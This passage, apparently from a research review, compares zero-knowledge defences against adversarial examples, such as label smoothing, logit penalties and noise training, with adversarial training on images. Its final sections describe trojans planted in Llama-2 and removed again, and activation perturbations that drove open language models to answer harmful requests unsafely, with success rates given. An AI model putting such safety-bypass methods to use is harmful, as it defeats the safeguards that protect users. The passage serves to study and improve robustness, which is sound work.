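In the lower two rows, where the networks also train on attacked images, the differences are about a point in either direction. These differences mean little, because Kanai and colleagues trained only one network per setting and chose the best setting separately for each attack. Masking may also be less of a problem here. *Guidance Through Surrogate* reports that label smoothing with large random noise hides gradients from PGD in networks trained on FGSM images, but that the effect is much weaker after training on iterative attacks.

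Summers and Dinneen built a stronger combination. The squared distance in adversarial logit pairing expands to

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

where a and b are the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy. Only the middle term compares the two images, while the outer terms are squeezing. The combination gives each part its own weight and replaces the middle term with a cross-entropy between the two predictions. It also uses mild label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

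| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| With adversarial pairing | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| With the full combination | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The combination added 5.9 points of accuracy under 1,000-step PGD and 2.5 under SPSA. The SPSA test used only 1,000 images, so part of the difference could be chance. The combination also lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points. Summers and Dinneen concluded that pairing and their own method probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 PGD steps do not reveal, but that some of the gain is real.

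Better evidence comes from the penalty of Fakorede and colleagues, which encourages confidence instead of limiting it. They measure the spread between the correct class's probability and the others as

√( Σₖ (pₖ − p_y)² / (n − 1) )

If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and nine others share the rest equally, the spread is 0.56. Training subtracts a multiple of the spread from the loss on each attacked image that the network classifies correctly. It skips misclassified images, because a wider spread there could lower the correct class's probability further.

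On CIFAR-10, the spread term raised a wide residual network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.9% to 53.6%, and clean accuracy barely changed. Averages over three training runs varied by about 0.1 points, so the gain is small but reliable. The gain under 20-step PGD was 0.5 points, whereas masking would produce a larger gain under PGD than under AutoAttack. If adversarial training can benefit from either more or less confidence, small logits are unlikely to be what makes a network robust.

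Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing helps more when it is concentrated on hard images. They first found that removing the 10,000 hardest images from the CIFAR-10 training set raised accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 53.4%, whereas removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. Networks seem to memorise hard images during adversarial training without learning anything that generalises to new ones. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, but a network not trained on them got none right.

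Removing images also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so Lee and colleagues smoothed the images' labels instead. They train the network normally for 90 passes through the data and record how often it misclassifies each clean image. After that, the hardest image gets the most smoothing, the easiest gets none, and the rest get smoothing in proportion to their difficulty. For example, if the hardest image has a target of 0.7 for its correct class, an image half as difficult has a target of 0.85.

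Under the A³ attack at 8/255, difficulty-based smoothing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.8% to 54.0%. Spreading the same average amount of smoothing evenly over all images gave 52.0%. PGD can overstate robustness, as it seemed to on SVHN, where difficulty-based smoothing added 24 points under PGD (from 52.9% to 76.5%) but only seven under A³ (from 35.2% to 42.0%).

These gains of about two points leave the networks some 20 points short of the 73.7% yardstick on CIFAR-10.

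### A logit penalty with masked inputs

In the most recent attempt to do without adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a logit penalty with masking. They fine-tune a network that was trained normally on CIFAR-10. In each batch, they select the images that the network misclassifies or classifies with less than 20% confidence. For these images, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, multiply each pixel by its gradient after normalising both, and find the pixels with the largest products. They then blend random values into those pixels and train on the result. Unlike Gaussian noise, the method uses information that attacks also use, since it computes the same gradient as FGSM, but it doesn't use the gradient to push images towards a wrong answer.

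The logit penalty is the average squared logit after subtracting the mean of the image's logits. This is logit squeezing without the mean, which has no effect on the softmax output. Another term pulls the prediction for the masked image towards the prediction for a blank image of the same average brightness. A blank image contains no object, so this term probably also discourages confidence, much as label smoothing does. Zhang and colleagues tested the two terms only together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

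The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across three attacks with a budget of 8/255: 20-step PGD, AutoPGD with cross-entropy, and AutoPGD with the scale-free loss. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness.

| Network | Masking only | Masking and penalties | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 14.0% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
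| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.2% | 21.9% | 28.1% |

With masking alone, the ResNet-18 had at least 77% accuracy under both cross-entropy attacks, which made it look more robust than it was. Adding the penalties halved its accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy but greatly raised it under the scale-free loss, so they probably also made the model somewhat more robust. They added almost no robustness to the ViT-Tiny, a small transformer.

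Fine-tuning took a quarter to half as long as TRADES, and the ResNet-18 was 13 points more accurate on clean images. But the TRADES baseline was weak, with 74.6% clean accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES that reached 82.7% on clean images and 49.0% under the full AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' model was 12 points less accurate under attack, even though they ran only some of the AutoAttack attacks. They present their method as a test of a theory, not as a finished defence.

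## Which unseen attacks the defences were tested on

One argument for zero-knowledge training is that a network that never trained on a particular attack might cope better with new ones. An attack can be new in three ways. It can use a new search algorithm within the same perturbation budget. It can use a larger budget, or one measured in a different norm. Or it can make a different kind of change, such as blurring or rotating an image or rewording a prompt.

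To test whether a defence's robustness extends beyond the perturbation budget, experimenters have to change the size, norm or kind of perturbation. A new attack algorithm that stays within the budget does not test this. If it breaks an image, the network was never robust on that image, even if earlier attacks failed.

### New algorithms within the same budget

Most tests of zero-knowledge defences have used new algorithms at the standard budget, and adversarially trained networks do much better in them. The Square Attack, for example, broke nearly every image on the paired and squeezed MNIST networks, but did no more damage to the network of Mądry and colleagues than the best white-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran it on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, where it lowered the best known figure for accuracy under attack only from 93.33% to 92.58%. Both networks were standard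 targets that many researchers had attacked with no limit on computation, so there were probably few weaknesses left to find. On MNIST, at least, adversarial training also seems to protect against attacks that don't use gradients.

### What tuning tells the defender

Zero-knowledge defenders do not train on attacks, but they usually run attacks to choose the noise level and the penalty weight. Shafahi and colleagues list MNIST results for nearly 40 combinations of noise, penalty and training length, each scored under 40-step PGD at the standard budget of 0.3 (0–1 scale). These are the figures for label smoothing after 400,000 iterations, under the cross-entropy attack:

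| Smoothing α | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 79.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.75 | 75.2% | 78.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.95 | 74.0% | 74.2% | – |

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that σ should be larger than the attacker's budget, and on CIFAR-10 they used a σ of 2.5 to 5 times the budget. On MNIST, where the budget is 0.3, noise with σ = 0.5 changes about 55% of the pixels by more than the attacker is allowed to. However, their best MNIST network, which trained for two million iterations, used σ = 0.3, equal to the budget, and kept 83.6% accuracy. The same training with σ = 0.5 gave 77.9%.

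A defender who knew nothing about the attack would have to guess at these choices, and a wrong guess can leave accuracy low, as the 15.6% at σ = 0.1 showed. Tuning therefore gives a zero-knowledge defender much of the information that adversarial training uses, namely the norm and the size of the budget. It also reduces the savings in computation, because forty ordinary training runs take about as much computation as one run of 40-step PGD training with the same number of iterations. Adversarial training has settings to tune as well, but its most important one, the budget, can match the attacker's.

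Another drawback of tuning on accuracy under attack is that it favours settings that mislead the attack as well as those that make the network robust. Among the four smoothed CIFAR-10 networks in Shafahi and colleagues' main results, a defender who tuned on the cross-entropy attack alone would have chosen the network that came third under the attack on logits.

### A different norm

Adversarial training does not generalise reliably to other norms, which gives good support to the worry about overfitting to one attack. On MNIST, an L2 budget of 2.5 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.09 each or turn six black pixels completely white. An L∞ budget of 0.3 does not let an attacker turn black pixels white, but it allows a change of 0.3 to every pixel at once, which has an L2 norm of 8.4, so each budget allows perturbations that the other excludes. A network that resisted every L∞ perturbation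 of up to 0.3 would be certain to resist L2 perturbations only up to 0.3, because a larger L2 perturbation could change a single pixel by more than 0.3.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had trained on L∞ attacks, with several L2 budgets:

| L2 budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 runs | SignHunter | Bandits | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
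| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, the network appears to keep more than a third of its accuracy after 100 restarts of PGD, but a single run of the Square Attack removes almost all of it. Gradient masking therefore also occurs outside zero-knowledge defences. In L2, this network's gradients are about as unreliable for PGD as the squeezed networks' gradients are in L∞.

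SignHunter's figures are high for a different reason. It searches only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, which is 0.09 at an L2 budget of 2.5. This makes it an L∞ attack with less than a third of the budget used in training. The L2 version of the Square Attack, by contrast, can move perturbation from one part of the image to another and concentrate the change in a few small patches.

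Rounding could produce both the L∞ robustness and the misleading gradients. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of up to 0.3 disappears in the rounding, but turning six pixels from black to white still changes the rounded image. Like the one-pixel staircase, the rounding is also flat almost everywhere, so the gradient would not lead PGD to those six pixels. An adversarially trained network may learn an approximate version of this rounding.

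The failure in L2 does not show that zero-knowledge methods generalise better, because networks trained on Gaussian noise have the opposite weakness and withstand L2 attacks much better than L∞ attacks. The tests of ZK-GanDef with DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack do not help settle the question, because one cannot tell from the accuracy figures how large a perturbation the network withstood.

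Against L2 attacks, a noise-trained network may be more robust than an adversarially trained one. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a mean L2 distance of 2.66 to fool the MNIST network they had trained with noise alone. At a distance of 2.0, the Square Attack fooled the adversarially trained network on more than 80% of images. The comparison is rough because Carlini and Wagner targeted a specific wrong class, which takes a larger perturbation than causing any error.

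A defender who expects both L2 and L∞ attacks can train on both kinds of adversarial example. But generating both for every image roughly doubles the computation needed for PGD training, and the network is still not trained on changes that neither norm describes well.

### Random image corruptions

The best evidence for noise training comes from images that nobody has attacked. The damage from a faulty sensor or a poor lens doesn't depend on the network's gradient, so it is much more like the random perturbations in training than like an attack.

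In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after corrupting some of the training images with Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They tested it on clean images and on a test set with the same corruption in every image. They varied the share of corrupted training images from none to all and repeated each experiment ten times.

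A network trained on clean images classified only about 25% of the test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise affected 20% of the pixels. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%. Under the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to more than 80%. For Gaussian noise, corrupting just 5% of the training images greatly improved accuracy, although the strongest noise (σ = 0.5) still lowered it noticeably. Training with strong blur reduced accuracy on clean images more than training with the other corruptions did, especially when much of the training set was blurred.

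These corruptions are much larger than the perturbations in an attack. If CIFAR-10 pixel values average mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.25, replacing a fifth of the pixels with black or white produces a root-mean-square change of about 0.25 per pixel, eight times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. A network can therefore become almost insensitive to random changes and still fail under adversarial ones an eighth the size, as the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Sadig and colleagues did.

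However, each network faced only the type of corruption it had trained on, so the corruptions were not unseen. The experiment does not show whether training on Gaussian noise helps with blur. It might, because noise obscures fine detail and so encourages a network to rely on coarser features, which blur leaves intact. But blur removes information that a noisy image still contains, and a network trained on noise never has to classify images without it.

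### Attacks outside the training budget

A stricter test would use attacks that differ in kind from anything in training but still search for the network's weaknesses. Casper, Schulze and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They used 18 attacks from a benchmark of unforeseen adversaries that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2019, and left out its versions of FGSM and PGD because these resemble the attacks used in ordinary adversarial training.

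Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one epoch on PGD images, which usually made it less robust to the 18 other attacks. A few training runs did improve robustness, as Kaufmann and colleagues had also found, and one epoch of fine-tuning is much less than full adversarial training. Still, advocates of zero-knowledge training fear that defending a network against one kind of attack can weaken it against others, and this result is a direct example.

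Their remedy, latent adversarial training, keeps the attack but moves it inside the network. If f is the part of the network before a chosen layer and g the part after it, the method solves

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where the sum runs over the training images. The perturbation δ now changes the layer's activations instead of the pixels. Casper and colleagues expected this to help because later layers represent the image in terms of more abstract features. Many different changes to the pixels may disturb the same few features, so training on disturbed features could protect against changes that nobody listed in advance.

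The experiment included a control that is rare in this field, a set of networks trained with random latent perturbations of the same norm as the adversarial ones. The two methods differed only in how the perturbation's direction was chosen, so comparing them separates the benefit of training on perturbed activations from the benefit of choosing the worst perturbation.

For each method, Casper and colleagues tried several perturbation sizes and tested the network at several points during training. They then picked out the best trade-offs, the versions that no other version beat on both clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, all of these came from latent adversarial training rather than from random perturbations or adversarial training on pixels. Measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, latent adversarial training improved robustness to the 18 attacks 68% more than adversarial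 training on pixels did. They show the results for random perturbations only in plots, so the size of the gap between that method and latent adversarial training is less clear.

Casper and colleagues also tested for trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The ImageNet network had learned to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain patch or natural feature. They then fine-tuned it on images without the triggers. Latent adversarial training again gave all the best trade-offs, but its advantage over adversarial training on pixels was 68% for patches and only 1.5% for natural features.

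### Random and adversarial perturbations in language models

The same three methods performed more similarly on text. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, so Casper and colleagues replaced the attack on pixels with one on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input.

The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The tests used adversarial texts that people had written to fool such classifiers. Latent adversarial training did best where clean and robust performance were both fairly high, but elsewhere another method sometimes matched or beat it. Overall, it outperformed training against attacks on embeddings by 1.1% on the adversarial texts and 1.0% on trojans.

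For the experiments on text generation, Casper and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable texts with eight trojans. They then trained it further on desirable texts alone, using each of the three methods, and measured how much it forgot the undesirable texts and the trojans. On one dataset, latent adversarial training removed trojans better than training against attacks on embeddings, but on the other it did worse, although the trojans were the same. With some settings, all three methods, including random perturbations, made a trojan harder to remove. Casper and colleagues did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

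A more recent paper, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compared attacks instead of training. The researchers added perturbations to the activations of open language models while the models answered 100 harmful requests. One set of perturbations was random, and the other followed the sign of a gradient, as in FGSM. The table shows how often the models gave an unsafe answer. "Instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and base models have not.

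| Model | Best layer, random | Best layer, gradient | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

In the "any layer" columns, a request counts as a success if perturbing at least one layer produced an unsafe answer. The Qwen model has 28 layers, so a random attack gets 28 attempts at each request, much like an image attack with restarts. For a single layer, using the gradient roughly doubled the success rate on the instruct version of Llama. On the base version, the random perturbation did slightly better, but a five-point difference over 100 requests could easily be chance.

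Random perturbations do far more damage here than to images, probably mainly because they are so large. Gu and colleagues scaled each perturbation to match the mean and standard deviation of the activations at that layer, so the noise was as strong as the signal. The equivalent on CIFAR-10 would be σ = 0.25. The linear approximation behind the gradient step is also poor at that size. Gu and colleagues took only one step, and an attack with many smaller steps might widen the gap between gradient and random perturbations. In a separate test on a smaller model, they found that the loss rose much more steeply in the gradient direction than in a random one, as a linear model predicts.

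Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned models for only 20 steps to keep giving their original safe answers under random perturbations. Afterwards they blended the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability. On held-out examples, the average success rate of attacks on the most vulnerable layers fell from 57% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct and from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

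This is a zero-knowledge defence in the sense of Liu and colleagues, because its perturbations point in random directions. But the held-out examples were also made with random perturbations, so training and testing used the same kind of damage, as in the image-corruption test. Gu and colleagues did not train a second set of models on gradient-based perturbations, which would have shown how much protection the random ones fail to provide. A survey of such methods, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), also describes penalties that keep a model's output stable under random perturbations. According to the survey, regularisation usually takes less computation than adversarial training but can be less effective against targeted attacks.

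Rewording a prompt is a different kind of change, which ordinary users make without meaning harm. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found that for some questions, Llama-2-13b-chat's best answer had twice the quality score of its worst when only the wording changed. The worst-performing wordings tended to produce activations further from those of the original question, although the correlation was modest (0.36).

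Fu and Barez trained models on adversarial perturbations of the activations. They made each perturbation as large as possible while limiting the change in the loss, whereas standard adversarial training fixes the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss. They did this because a reworded question should look different to the model but still have the same answer. Training involved no reworded questions, so testing the models on them was a test of generalisation. The test used 100 questions with ten paraphrases each and compared every answer with one from GPT-4. Counting only each question's worst wording, the trained models won these comparisons 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often than models with ordinary fine-tuning. With only 100 questions, the smaller gains may be due to chance.
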